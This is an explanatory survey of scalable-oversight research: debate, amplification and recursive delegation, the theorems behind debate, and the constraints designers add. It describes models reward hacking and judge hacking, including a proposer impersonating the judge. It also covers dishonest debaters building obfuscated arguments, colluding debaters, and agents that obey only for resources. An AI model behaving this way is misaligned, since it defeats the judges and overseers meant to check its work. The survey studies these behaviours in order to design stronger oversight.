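# Outer Constraints for Debate and Delegation Schemes in AI Oversight

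## How debate, delegation and amplification train an AI, and what a constraint adds

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on how people can supervise an AI whose work they cannot check unaided. Several of its main schemes use other AIs to help. In debate, two AIs argue against each other in front of a judge. In amplification, a person answers hard questions by consulting many copies of a model, and the model then learns to reproduce the result. In recursive delegation, a model splits a task and passes the parts to copies of itself. Each scheme trains the model on a verdict or an answer, but the model can learn to earn a good verdict without being right or safe. Designers therefore add limits and conditions, called outer constraints, such as a cap on the length of an argument.

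Most of these schemes use reinforcement learning. A model produces an answer, a program or a person scores it, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A program can score a game of chess and a person can score a short summary, but *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes tasks that neither can score, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. One person can't perform such a task or judge an attempt at it, and learning from the outcomes is very slow because they take years to appear.

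Training still needs a score, which can come from a second model that reads the answer and gives a verdict. This method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind study, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) consider it natural for developers to use each generation of models to judge the next. The judge is then weaker than the model it rewards, and a wrong verdict in that model's favour gives it the same reward as a correct one.

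### Debate

A judge who cannot find the flaw in an answer may still recognise it once someone points it out. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, built a game on this idea. Two agents see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements. A human judge then picks the winner, and one agent's gain is the other's loss. Their example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge never has to survey everything relevant to the choice, only to follow one line of argument down to a point that the judge can settle. The proposal depends on an empirical claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. (With perfect players, the paper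 proves, a judge capable only of quick checks could settle any question in the very large complexity class PSPACE.)

Recent experiments often use a lopsided version with a proposer, who offers an answer, and a critic, whose reward comes from showing that it is wrong. One training round in the work of Kenton and colleagues runs as follows:

1. The proposer receives a competition-style mathematics problem, reasons in private, and writes out a solution with a final answer.
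2. The critic reads the problem and the solution and writes a critique.
3. The judge, a smaller model whose weights never change, reads all of this and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does so eight times independently.
4. The proposer's reward *r* is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic receives 1 − *r*. If six of the eight votes go to the proposer, the rewards are 0.75 and 0.25.
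5. The training algorithm updates the weights so that whatever earned more reward becomes more likely. A single model plays both roles under different prompts, so it learns to propose and to criticise at once.

The rewards always add up to one, which gives the players the same incentives as a zero-sum game. The judge has no answer key. For debate, the researchers used theirs only to measure the effects of training.

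Debate in this sense is a training method, and the finished system need not debate. Irving and colleagues note that when the system is used, it is enough to stop once the agents have stated their answers. Debate can also be used without training, to help a judge reach a better verdict on a particular answer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) study this use in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. The two uses carry different risks because models that debate without further training argue with the skill they already have, whereas training repeatedly updates models toward whatever persuades the judge. A good result without training is therefore weak evidence about how debate will perform as a training method.

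Researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues to the judge without an opponent, to find out what the opponent contributes. Some older experiments assigned the consultant a side, which could force it to defend an answer it would not have given and made consultancy look worse than it needed to. Elasky and colleagues use open consultancy, in which the model argues for its own answer.

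### Amplification and recursive delegation

Amplification gives the overseer assistants instead of opposing debaters. One test task from Christiano and colleagues shows a full cycle. A fixed rule sends each of 64 items to a new position, and the question is where item *x* ends up after twelve applications of the rule. The overseer can look up a single application but cannot work out twelve at once. So the overseer asks one copy of the current model where *x* lands after six applications, gets *y*, then asks another copy where *y* lands after six more, and gets *z*, which is the answer. The overseer and the copies of the model together form the amplified system.

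Next comes distillation. The model learns to predict *z* directly from the original question, with no subquestions in between. Once it can do that, the overseer can use it to answer questions about twenty-four applications, and the cycle repeats. At the very start the model answers at random, so the first useful lessons come from the overseer alone. A second model gradually learns to imitate the overseer's choice of subquestions and generates the bulk of the training data, because human time is expensive. (In these experiments a hand-written algorithm stood in for the human.)

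The paper's example of a realistic task is comparing two designs for a public transport system. The overseer asks about their usefulness, cost and risks. The question about cost breaks down into construction, maintenance and disruption, and the question about construction leads to a search for comparable projects. Combining the answers requires value judgements, such as how to weigh present costs against later ones. The model has no outside measure of which design is better, and the goal exists only in how the human combines the answers. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes the imagined end point of this process, called HCH, as a tree of humans who can each consult further copies of the same tree. Researchers disagree about whether a tree of trustworthy parts would be trustworthy as a whole.

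The basic version of amplification trains by imitation and uses no reward. But Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would involve learning a reward function from the amplified system and then training the model to maximise it. That training would again optimise the model for a judge's approval.

In recursive delegation, the model decides how to split the work. Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, trained a language model that can launch copies of itself. In one test, the model answers questions about Dungeons & Dragons game transcripts at least 55,000 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), though it could handle only 32,000 tokens at a time during training. The top agent cuts the transcript into chunks, starts a sub-agent on each with a written goal, and combines their results. Each sub-agent can split its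 chunk further.

Every agent in the resulting tree earns a reward for its own task plus a bonus for its children's:

R = s + λ × (average s of its immediate children)

Here *s* is a success score between 0 and 1, and λ sets the size of the bonus. With λ at 0.4, as in the transcript test, an agent that succeeds while one of its two children fails earns 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.2. The bonus uses the children's average score, so an agent gains nothing merely by launching more of them. The top-level question has a known answer, but the model invented the subtasks, so they have no answer key. In the transcript test another language model judged them, so the problem of the fallible judge recurs at every branch of the tree.

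### How selection finds a judge's errors

How much a judge's errors matter depends on optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly a process selects for high reward. More training steps increase this pressure, and so does best-of-n, which draws n answers and keeps the one the judge scores highest. Best-of-n doesn't change the AI's weights, and it approximates what training might do with less compute. Arcadia Alignment's *debate with self play best of n optimization* uses it to test debate rules before a training run.

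Suppose a judge accepts every correct answer but also 10% of false ones. If the model is right half the time, then out of 1,000 answers the judge accepts 500 correct and 50 false, so 91% of the accepted answers are correct. On a harder question, the model might be right only 5% of the time. The judge then accepts all 50 correct answers and 95 of the 950 false ones, so only 34% of the accepted answers are correct, even though the judge is as reliable as before.

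Drawing more answers does not remove this ceiling. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the exact formula for a system that picks at random among the accepted answers. Let *p* be the chance that one answer is correct and *f* the judge's rate of false acceptance. For a judge who accepts every correct answer, the chance of accepting any one answer is s = p + f(1 − p), where *s* no longer stands for a success score. The chance that the system hands in a correct answer after n independent draws is

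(p / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ)

The second factor approaches 1 as n grows, and success stops at p/s.

Many systems choose the top-scoring answer instead of a random accepted one, which can give a much worse result. Suppose the judge scores 1% of false answers above every correct answer, and scores every correct answer above the other false answers. The table applies Iyengar's formulas to the harder question.

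| Answers drawn | A correct one is among them | Random accepted answer: correct | Random accepted answer: false | Top-scoring answer: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 27% | 52% | 37% |
| 36 | 84% | 34% | 65% | 60% |
| 100 | 99% | 34% | 66% | 38% |
| 500 | over 99% | 34% | 66% | 1% |

In the last column, selection helps up to about 36 draws and then makes the result much worse, even though the winning score keeps rising on average. Iyengar proves that as n grows, the success rate under top-score selection approaches the share of correct answers among those at the very top of the judge's scale. That share may be higher or lower than the average among accepted answers, so a judge's overall error rate is a poor guide to how well it will perform under strong selection.

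Real checkers show a similar pattern. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, had human experts re-mark mathematics answers that an automatic verifier had passed. Of the passed answers, 28% were wrong when the model had needed two attempts to get a pass, 35% when it had needed three or four, and 49% when it had needed five to eight. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), flipping 10% of a perfect checker's verdicts cut best-of-32 accuracy on school mathematics questions from 77% to 53%.

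Training can have a larger effect than selection because it changes which answers the model produces. A kind of false answer that starts as one answer in a hundred can become the usual output if it earns the most reward. False acceptances therefore do more harm in a reward signal than false rejections. As Elasky and colleagues point out, a false acceptance teaches the model that flawed reasoning works, while a false rejection only withholds reward from a good answer.

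### Two kinds of capability, and five kinds of constraint

A model's win rate can rise because it gets better at the task or at persuading the judge. "Capability maximisation", which means training a model only to raise its score, rewards both equally.

Better persuasion leads to judge hacking, winning reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task. This is a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well in ways the designer did not intend. In Kenton and colleagues' runs without a critic, for instance, the proposer learned to insert text that impersonated the judge. Arcadia Alignment worries that on hard-to-verify questions, models will become persuasive faster than they become accurate.

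Real skill at the task raises other worries. It widens the gap in ability between model and judge, and in debate it can make one player much stronger than the other. Irving and colleagues warn that the stronger debater may then be able to tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. Skill also does not show what a model's aims are. Hubinger describes agents that follow human instructions only because they expect this to bring them more resources. Such an agent would do well in training for as long as it held that expectation.

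An outer constraint is a limit or condition that a designer adds to the players, judge, training or use of a scheme because the reward for winning or approval may not be enough. It differs from "outer alignment", which in Hubinger's usage is a property of the training objective, namely that people would like a model that truly pursued it. Candidate constraints fall into five groups: rules on speech, rules on payoffs and turns, limits on optimisation, limits on delegation, and conditions on use.

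Rules on speech govern what the players may say and how much. Irving and colleagues favoured short statements partly for security. They thought a single short sentence was unlikely to manipulate a person into doing something dangerous, so a manipulator would need several turns, and the opponent could expose the attempt. Kenton and colleagues capped critiques at 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted reward in proportion to any excess. Under such limits, a critic may not have room to explain a subtle error.

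Designers can also change the turn order and the rewards. If speaking first or second gives an advantage, the players can make their statements simultaneously, or debate twice with the order reversed. A win-or-lose reward also gives a losing debater a reason to gamble on a misleading claim, and Irving and colleagues suggest that a graded score could make such gambles lower the debater's score on average. They advise against rewarding both players whenever both seem honest, because nobody has a definition of honesty to build into the reward, so the two could collude on lies that are consistent with each other.

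Limits on optimisation restrict the search itself. A designer can stop training early, cap the number of draws, or use a quantiliser, an agent that picks at random from the top fraction of its options instead of always taking the best. On the harder question above, picking at random from the top 6% of answers would give a correct one about 83% of the time, a higher rate than best-of-n reaches at any n. The rate would be 5% for the top 1% and 25% for the top 20%, so the limit works well only if the designer has some idea of where the judge's worst errors lie. *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* uses quantilisers to vary the optimisation pressure on debaters and compares debate with consultancy as that pressure rises.

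With delegation, the simplest limits are on size. Gandhi and colleagues cap the depth of the tree and the number of steps each agent may take, which bounds the computation but doesn't make the reports passed up the tree accurate. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses accuracy by having the parent agent write grading criteria for each subtask, which the same model later applies. Because the solver and grader share one set of weights, rewarding the criteria for success on the whole task could push both towards inflated grades. The system therefore freezes the criteria before the child starts work. It also trains the writing of criteria against an outside verifier or judge, rewarding criteria that rank real successes above real failures.

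Conditions on use concern when developers may rely on the outcome. Elasky and colleagues propose an audit before deployment to test whether the critic can tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can, and whether the judge checks the critic's claims or merely repeats them. In 2025, Buhl and colleagues set a more demanding standard by sketching a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to deploy. As Elasky and colleagues summarise it, the argument needs a trustworthy reward signal from debate, plus assumptions about whether training converges, whether the model explores enough of its options, and whether it can win with obfuscated arguments. An obfuscated argument has a flaw somewhere in its steps that neither side can find with reasonable effort.

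## What the theorems about debate assume

Several theorems support debate, but each holds only under conditions that rewarding debaters for winning does not ensure. The first assumed players with unlimited computing power. A later one requires an argument short enough to write out in full, and the most recent ones require a conclusion that still holds when parts of its argument contain small errors. A designer who wants one of these guarantees has to impose its conditions or check that they hold, so the conditions are outer constraints.

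The theorems belong to complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. In the theorems, a polynomial-time algorithm stands in for the human judge. The number of steps such an algorithm takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, which computer scientists use as a rough definition of "fast enough". The class PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is finding perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns.

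### One path down a tree of claims

Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 that if both debaters play perfectly, a polynomial-time judge can settle any problem in PSPACE. In their illustration, the question is how many primes lie below one million. Suppose the proposer answers 78,499, when the true count is 78,498. The proposer must then give one count for the numbers below 500,000 and another for the rest. The two counts must add up to 78,499, so at least one is wrong, and the critic points to a wrong one. The proposer splits that range in half again, and after about twenty rounds a single number is left. The judge checks whether it is prime.

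The judge has done some addition and tested one number, although the full tree of claims has a million leaves. A proposer that always gives true counts cannot lose, because every path ends in a true claim.

The general proof turns a PSPACE problem into the question of whether the proposer can win a game whatever the critic says. The two take turns making statements, starting with the proposer, and a quick check at the end decides who won. A debate is one play of this game. Without a critic, the judge could settle only problems in NP, the class of problems where a correct "yes" has a certificate that is quick to check.

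The judge's effort can be very small. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures it by the number of bits of a debate the judge must read. For a function that a circuit of size *s* can compute, log(*s*) + 3 bits are enough, which is about 23 bits for a circuit with a million gates. In this theory, the players have the difficult task.

The theorem avoids that difficulty by assuming optimal play, with unlimited computing power for both players. In the example, the critic has to know which of the two counts is wrong. Finding out is easy for numbers below one million, but for numbers up to 200 bits long, the best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes around 2¹⁰⁰ steps. A real critic might know that the total is wrong without knowing which half contains the error.

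Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only" and list hopes that the theorem does not cover. One is that both debaters tell the truth at every equilibrium, meaning every pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching. Another is that training can find such an equilibrium and stay near it.

### Writing the whole argument down

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, removed the need for unlimited computing power on the honest side. Let *T* be the number of steps it takes to solve the problem. In the simplest version of their protocol:

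1. The proposer writes out every step of the solution.
2. The critic points to one step that it says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step alone, consulting human judgement at most once.

An honest critic can find an error by going through the steps, which takes little more work than solving the problem. In the paper's main results for predictable judges, the honest side needs on the order of *T* log *T* steps, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant as *T* grows.

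People often disagree about a single step, so the paper also covers judgements that vary at random. In a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, for example, the proposer might estimate that three out of four people would see a clear flaw in a particular study. If the critic disputes this, human raters look at the study, and the proposer wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to three quarters.

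This version also requires that if no single judgement's probability shifts by more than a small amount δ, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most *K* × δ, for some modest number *K*. An average over many people's yes-or-no answers meets this condition, but whether an odd number of them said yes does not, because one changed answer reverses the result. The number of human judgements grows with *K*², and a constant number can still be large. With *K* = 1, the protocol as printed draws about 20 million samples to settle one disputed step. The theorem is about how the required work grows, and a practical version would need a test that uses far fewer samples.

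The more serious restriction is that the proposer must write out a complete argument that people could check step by step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), a follow-up post by the same researchers, explains why this may be impossible. A model may have learned a shortcut from its training data, and an argument that replaces the shortcut with steps people can check could be as long as the whole dataset. If the proposer instead states the shortcut's results as claims and unpacks only the claim that the critic disputes, the critic again has to know which claim is wrong.

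### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes what happened when people played this game, debating physics problems before human judges. The judges had passed a test of attention and critical reasoning but failed at least one easier physics question, so the problems were probably too hard for them to solve alone.

The researchers found several ways for debaters to cheat and changed the rules to prevent them. A debater could make a vague statement and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. The researchers therefore added cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement (human debaters used a teammate instead). Win-or-lose scoring also rewarded overconfidence. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true, a debater that says 99.99% beats an honest one 98% of the time. To fix this,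 the researchers adopted a scoring rule that gives accurate probabilities the highest score on average.

They had no remedy for obfuscated arguments. To build one, a dishonest debater picks a subclaim that would support the wrong answer but has about a 50% chance of being true. It argues from that subclaim, then defends the subclaim in the same way. In a formal logic version, suppose *F* is false and *A* is as likely to be true as not. The debater asserts *A*, and also that *A* implies *F*. Exactly one of these claims is false, and nobody knows which. Applying the trick to both gives four claims, one of which is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and any one of them is almost certainly true.

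Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography, in which a quick test shows that a very large number is not prime. The dishonest debater picks a value *X* and claims that the number has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but reliably saying which would amount to factoring the number. A judge might still see through this argument, because the honest debater can explain that factoring is hard. The dishonest physics arguments were more troubling because honest ones looked much the same. The researchers mapped two honest arguments as trees of claims, and less than half of each tree already contained around 30 claims. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to favour the honest side.

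Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would find its flaws, which means the argument must be either small or robust enough to be correct unless it contains many errors. If the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the guarantee covers only the class MA instead of PSPACE. MA is roughly the class of problems whose proofs are short enough to write out and quick to check. Doubly-efficient debate works within the same limit.

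*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores one repair. The critic could multiply two primes of its own choosing and ask a fresh copy of the proposer about the factors of the product. If the copy wrongly claims that some range contains no factor, the critic can reveal the factor in that range and show that the proposer claims knowledge it does not have. The repair needs test questions that the critic can answer and that the proposer cannot distinguish from the disputed question. The post describes puzzles for which creating a question with a known answer is as hard as solving the question. The proposer could also avoid making a false claim by replying that it does not know.

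### Prover-estimator debate

In prover-estimator debate, which first appeared in 2025, the proposer becomes a prover and the critic becomes an estimator, which only assigns probabilities and no longer has to find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the current version.

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the true answer is yes.
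2. The prover splits the current claim into a few subclaims. It also states whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how the truth of one bears on the truth of another.
4. A program draws a set of true-or-false values from these probabilities and works out what they imply for the current claim. The prover gains on average if the new probabilities differ from the old estimate in the direction it predicted, and loses on average if they differ in the other direction.
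5. The prover chooses the subclaim whose estimate it wants to dispute. That subclaim becomes the current claim, and the process repeats with higher stakes.
6. In the last round, a human verdict takes the place of the estimator's probabilities.

The estimator's payoff is always the negative of the prover's. The prover also receives a small reward at the start if its answer matches a random draw from the estimator's first probability.

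An estimator can beat a dishonest prover without finding the flaw in its argument. Suppose the prover gives an obfuscated argument made of 100 claims, all of which must hold. Exactly one is false, and neither side knows which, so the estimator can give each claim a probability of 0.99. To earn a large reward, the prover has to pick the false claim, where that estimate is badly wrong. It will almost certainly pick a true claim instead, where the estimate is off by only 0.01. If it obfuscates again in the next round, the error falls to about 0.0001.

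Suppose that the prover is honest and all 100 claims are true. A dishonest estimator can give the same probabilities as before. Each is off by only 0.01, but together they let the estimator deny a true conclusion. The honest case and the obfuscated one look almost identical to a judge, because the estimates are the same and a spot check would nearly always find a true claim in either case.

The estimate of the conclusion's probability remains fragile even if the estimator treats the claims as independent. If each of the 100 claims has a probability of 0.99, the conclusion has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. If each has a probability of 0.98, the result is about 0.13. A change of one percentage point per claim, which is finer than most people can judge on a vague question, reduces the result by nearly two thirds. Small errors in assessing the claims one at a time can therefore produce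 a large error about the conclusion.

The stability condition rules out such arguments. Let *z* be the true answers to the subclaims and *M* the rule that combines them into an answer to the main claim. Take any probability distribution over possible answers *z′* in which each separate answer is wrong with probability at most ε. The split is ρ-stable if, for every such distribution and every ε above zero,

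P[M(z′) ≠ M(z)] ≤ ρ × ε

If exactly one of the 100 claims, chosen at random, is false, then ε is 0.01 and the combined answer is certain to be wrong, so ρ must be at least 100. By contrast, ρ is only 4 for the claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two thirds of them do. At least a sixth of all the studies would have to switch from favourable to unfavourable to overturn that majority, and the best way to hide the change gives each favourable study a one-in-four chance of being wrong.

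An earlier preprint defined stability through conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. If exactly one of the 100 claims is false and the first 99 turn out to be true, the last has zero probability of being true. The estimator's separate estimate of 0.99 for that claim looks almost perfect, but it is a huge error when measured by conditional probabilities.

Under the corrected theorem, an honest prover earns at least a known minimum against any estimator if the prover can split the problem stably and knows the answers to the subclaims. Against a prover that often gives wrong answers, some estimator can hold the average payoff below that minimum, even if the prover's arguments are unstable or obfuscated. Stability is therefore necessary for usefulness but not for safety, because the protocol errs toward rejecting true arguments rather than accepting false ones.

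Irving explained in an online discussion that the safety half also requires the estimator to have the prover's knowledge, for example because the two are copies of one model. The bound on the estimator's size also grows with 2 to the power 3*q*, where *q* is the number of subclaims in each split. That factor is 64 for two subclaims, about a billion for ten, and impractically large for a hundred. Splitting the 100 claims two at a time avoids this growth but not the instability, because a pair of claims that must both hold has ρ = 2, and over seven levels of pairs these values multiply to 128.

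### How much the result changes

In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a summary published with the original preprint, Barnes praised the mathematics but argued that it should not greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. According to Barnes, a cautious judge could always stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part is accepting honest arguments that look the same, and the new protocol still rejects those. Barnes added that the protocol does not solve the examples in the 2020 post.

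Irving agreed, and the paper had already stated that it offered one route to stability and had not settled whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. Irving also thought that most experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect obfuscation. Another researcher, Jacob Pfau, asked whether the guarantee against false arguments should count for more. Barnes replied that obfuscation had always been a problem of recognising honest arguments.

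Barnes is right about that problem, but the safety guarantee is still useful for training, where false acceptances do more harm than false rejections. The new protocol shifts errors from false acceptances to false rejections. It also lets an estimator with computing power comparable to the prover's obtain that guarantee, which a general policy of caution does not do. The drawback is that this training would give a model little incentive to produce correct but delicate arguments, such as long proofs in which every step must hold.

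How serious that drawback is depends on how often stable arguments exist. Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that they exist when enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth, because a majority vote can absorb a few errors. The judge must still decide whether the evidence is independent. For example, ten news reports that repeat one source would not count as ten pieces. For mathematics, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using software to check formal proofs and debate to handle the less precise claims.

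Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) show in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that, within the standard model, even a better protocol couldn't accept unstable arguments efficiently. They first make stability an explicit rule of the game. The proposer splits a claim into parts and answers each one. The critic then calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those answers, using a measure called fractional block sensitivity, which is equivalent to ρ. If the sensitivity exceeds a fixed cap, the proposer loses at once. Otherwise the critic picks a part at random, favouring the parts that matter most, and the debate continues on that part until a person checks the last claim.

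The critic does not need to know which answer is false. If the proposer's original answer is wrong, a debate with *d* levels catches the error with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. The table applies this formula to debates with three levels, each with the same structure.

| What the conclusion needs | ρ | Lowest chance of catching a false answer in one debate | Debates needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
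| All of 100 claims hold | 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 4.6 million |
| A majority of 99 studies, when exactly 50 agree | 50 | 1 in 125,000 | About 580,000 |
| A majority of studies, when two thirds agree | 4 | 1 in 64 | About 290 |

This protocol's guarantee is also stronger because it holds for every individual question, whereas the prover-estimator theorem covers an average over questions. Under this protocol, honest play is each side's best strategy whatever the other side does.

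Li and colleagues then prove that any reliable protocol needs on the order of ρᵈ human judgements for such a tree of claims, even if an honest critic helps the judge. The proof treats human judgement as a black box, so the protocol can ask for verdicts but cannot examine how a person reaches them. All earlier theory of debate makes the same assumption. Any reliable protocol would therefore need some further assumption, about human judgement or about the debaters, to accept unstable arguments with far fewer judgements.

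### Learning to debate with an unknown judge

Most of these theorems describe the best strategies for a known game, but in training, the debaters don't know at first which arguments the judge will accept. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies how many mistakes the debaters make while they learn this. In each round, a question arrives, the proposer answers it, the two sides argue, and the judge gives a verdict, but nobody tells the debaters the true answer. A round counts as a mistake if the proposer's answer is false, whatever the verdict.

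All critics do equally well at minimising their losses against the worst possible opponent, although this is an obvious goal for each debater. The worst opponent is a proposer that is always right and always has an unbeatable argument, so every critic, including one that never tries, loses every round against it.

Lechner and colleagues construct a small case in which such a critic ruins the learning. The proposer answers one yes-or-no question and supports its answer with one of two arguments. If it uses the sound argument, the judge gives the true answer whatever the critic replies, but if it uses the unsound one, the judge adopts whichever answer the critic names. The proposer picks an answer and an argument at random, keeps them while it wins, and tries another combination after a loss.

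A lazy critic always names the same answer as the proposer. With probability 1/4, the proposer starts with the false answer and the unsound argument, and the judge agrees with it from then on. Over 1,000 rounds, the expected number of mistakes is at least 250. Yet the proposer's expected losses never exceed 1.5, so its win rate looks excellent.

The researchers propose minimising regret instead. A debater's regret is the number of losses it could have avoided. The critic's losses therefore count unless the proposer gave the true answer with an unbeatable argument. In the example, a critic that always names the opposite answer has no regret. It defeats every wrong combination, and the expected number of mistakes falls to at most 1.5, however long the training lasts.

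The same measure gives a general guarantee. Let *U* be the number of rounds out of *T* in which the proposer was right and unbeatable. None of these contains a mistake, so there are at most *T* − *U* mistakes. Exactly one debater loses each round, so *T* equals the proposer's losses plus the critic's. Subtracting *U* from the critic's losses gives the critic's regret, and all of the proposer's losses count as regret because a correct answer with the right argument was always available. It follows that

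mistakes ≤ proposer's regret + critic's regret

This guarantee depends on how low the debaters can keep their regret. A designer cannot tell from the wins and losses in a training log which losses were unavoidable, so they would need a learning method known to keep regret low. Low regret may also be unattainable. In another constructed case, competing debaters that minimise their worst-case regret can still be wrong in half of all rounds, while two cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues suggest that cooperative training deserves more study. However, their cooperating debaters share the goal of finding the truth, and designers usually set debaters against each other because they cannot assume this goal.

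The results also depend on a reliable judge. Suppose cooperating debaters could learn from a perfect judge with at most *D* mistakes, but the real judge gives *k* wrong verdicts. In ordinary online learning, those verdicts add roughly *k* mistakes, but in some cases of debate every learner makes on the order of *k* × *D* mistakes, because one misleading verdict can undo much of what the debaters have learned.

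### From equilibrium to training

An equilibrium theorem describes the strategies at which training might settle but gives little help in reaching them. The theorem for prover-estimator debate uses a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator then responds as well as it can. At every such equilibrium, the prover answers nearly all questions correctly. For this result to hold after training with ρ = 4, three levels of debate and a target of 95% accuracy, each player must be within about 0.00004 of its best achievable payoff, when total payoffs are on the order of 1. The prover must also have stable and answerable arguments for all but about one question in 25,000.

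The theorem shows that a good estimator exists, but not how to train one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct the estimator by repeatedly correcting its probabilities against the true answers. Obtaining those answers would take exponential computing power, and they note that nobody could run this procedure. The construction proves only that the finished estimator would be small enough to use, and reinforcement learning might never find it.

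This gap also weakens a check that the researchers propose, judging training's success by the prover's average payoff. At equilibrium, a high payoff means that the prover is nearly always correct, but before then it may only mean that the estimator is still weak.

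## Why delegating to aligned parts may not give an aligned whole

Debate relies on a contest between two players, whereas amplification relies on cooperation. The overseer divides a question among copies of a model that all try to help. In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disputed the argument that a group whose members all mean well should behave well. Paul Christiano, who had proposed amplification, answered the objections one by one, but he agreed that well-meaning members are not enough and named several further conditions. These conditions are outer constraints because training a model to imitate its overseer does not supply them.

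### A bureaucracy in which nobody sees the whole

Christiano once described an amplified system as people who each live for a single day and pass one another's phone numbers around, with no one understanding the whole. Yudkowsky called this a Chinese Room Bureaucracy. In John Searle's thought experiment, a person who knows only English follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters, and the room as a whole gives fluent answers in Chinese. If someone asks the room to order dinner, the person inside cannot express a taste in food. Yudkowsky argued that the same is true of moral values, because people can apply their values only to what they understand.

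In the argument's test case, each member starts the day knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by evening. Together they must invent Hessian-free optimisation, a technique for training neural networks that uses second derivatives. If they succeed, no member will understand the design, so none can tell whether someone is using it for good or ill.

Christiano replied that the case for amplification had never been that a system of aligned neurons is aligned. On this view, a system goes wrong because some process inside it selects for the wrong thing. The plan is to start with weak agents that contain no such process, combine them in a way that adds ability without creating one, and repeat. Christiano wrote that amplification works only "if we can improve capability without doing unaligned optimization".

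This condition concerns how the members combine their work, and sensible members with good intentions can still break it by accident. In Christiano's example, an overseer first asks, "What does the user want?" and receives a description of the user's values. The overseer then asks which behaviour is best according to that description. Each question is reasonable, but the second starts a search for whatever scores highest on a description that may be slightly wrong. To avoid this, the overseer has to know which kinds of optimisation cause trouble, and Christiano regarded identifying them as an unsolved theoretical problem.

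### No outside score

Yudkowsky's second objection is to the comparison between amplification and programs such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go. In AlphaGo, a search through possible moves finds better play than the network alone, the network learns to imitate the search, and the cycle repeats. But the rules of Go also determine who won, and this result corrects the network whenever its evaluations drift.

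Yudkowsky asked what would happen without that correction to a Go network whose moves get somewhat better when it runs for longer. A designer trains a second network to jump straight to the state that the first reaches after 100 steps, runs the second for another 200 steps, and repeats the process. The moves improve only until the original network's output would stop changing with more steps. Further rounds reproduce that output, which may be bad Go.

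Christiano accepted that amplification can't do better than letting a human think indefinitely, but expected people to reach good enough answers eventually, even if each worked only briefly. Yudkowsky was more hopeful about a civilisation of long-lived Christianos than about a chain of less able people who each work for one day. Training requires short working times, because nobody could collect enough examples if each took a person a month.

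The lack of a score also has a benefit, because the model has no fixed measure to exploit. But the scheme then relies entirely on HCH, the imagined tree of humans who consult further copies of the tree. If HCH would settle on a bad answer, a model that learned perfectly from amplification would give the same bad answer.

### A program that does its job and something else

Yudkowsky's third objection, the "X-and-only-X" problem, is that rewarding a program for doing X is much easier than making sure it does X and has no hidden second purpose Y. For example, testing whether a program solves Rubik's Cubes is easy, and a training algorithm can reward it for doing so in few moves. But the program would still pass every test if it also manipulated the computer's memory to emit mobile phone signals.

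Exact imitation would avoid the problem, since a perfect copy of a trustworthy person has no purposes that the person lacks. Yudkowsky thought this was the most valuable idea in the scheme but doubted that anyone could achieve it. Imitating a person exactly may take more ability than outperforming them, just as a human would need pencil and paper to imitate a pocket calculator. The safety of an inexact copy depends on what kind of errors it makes. A copy that behaves like Christiano with a slightly lower IQ would probably be safe, but one that merely passes for human in conversation could have any harmful property that its examiners can't detect.

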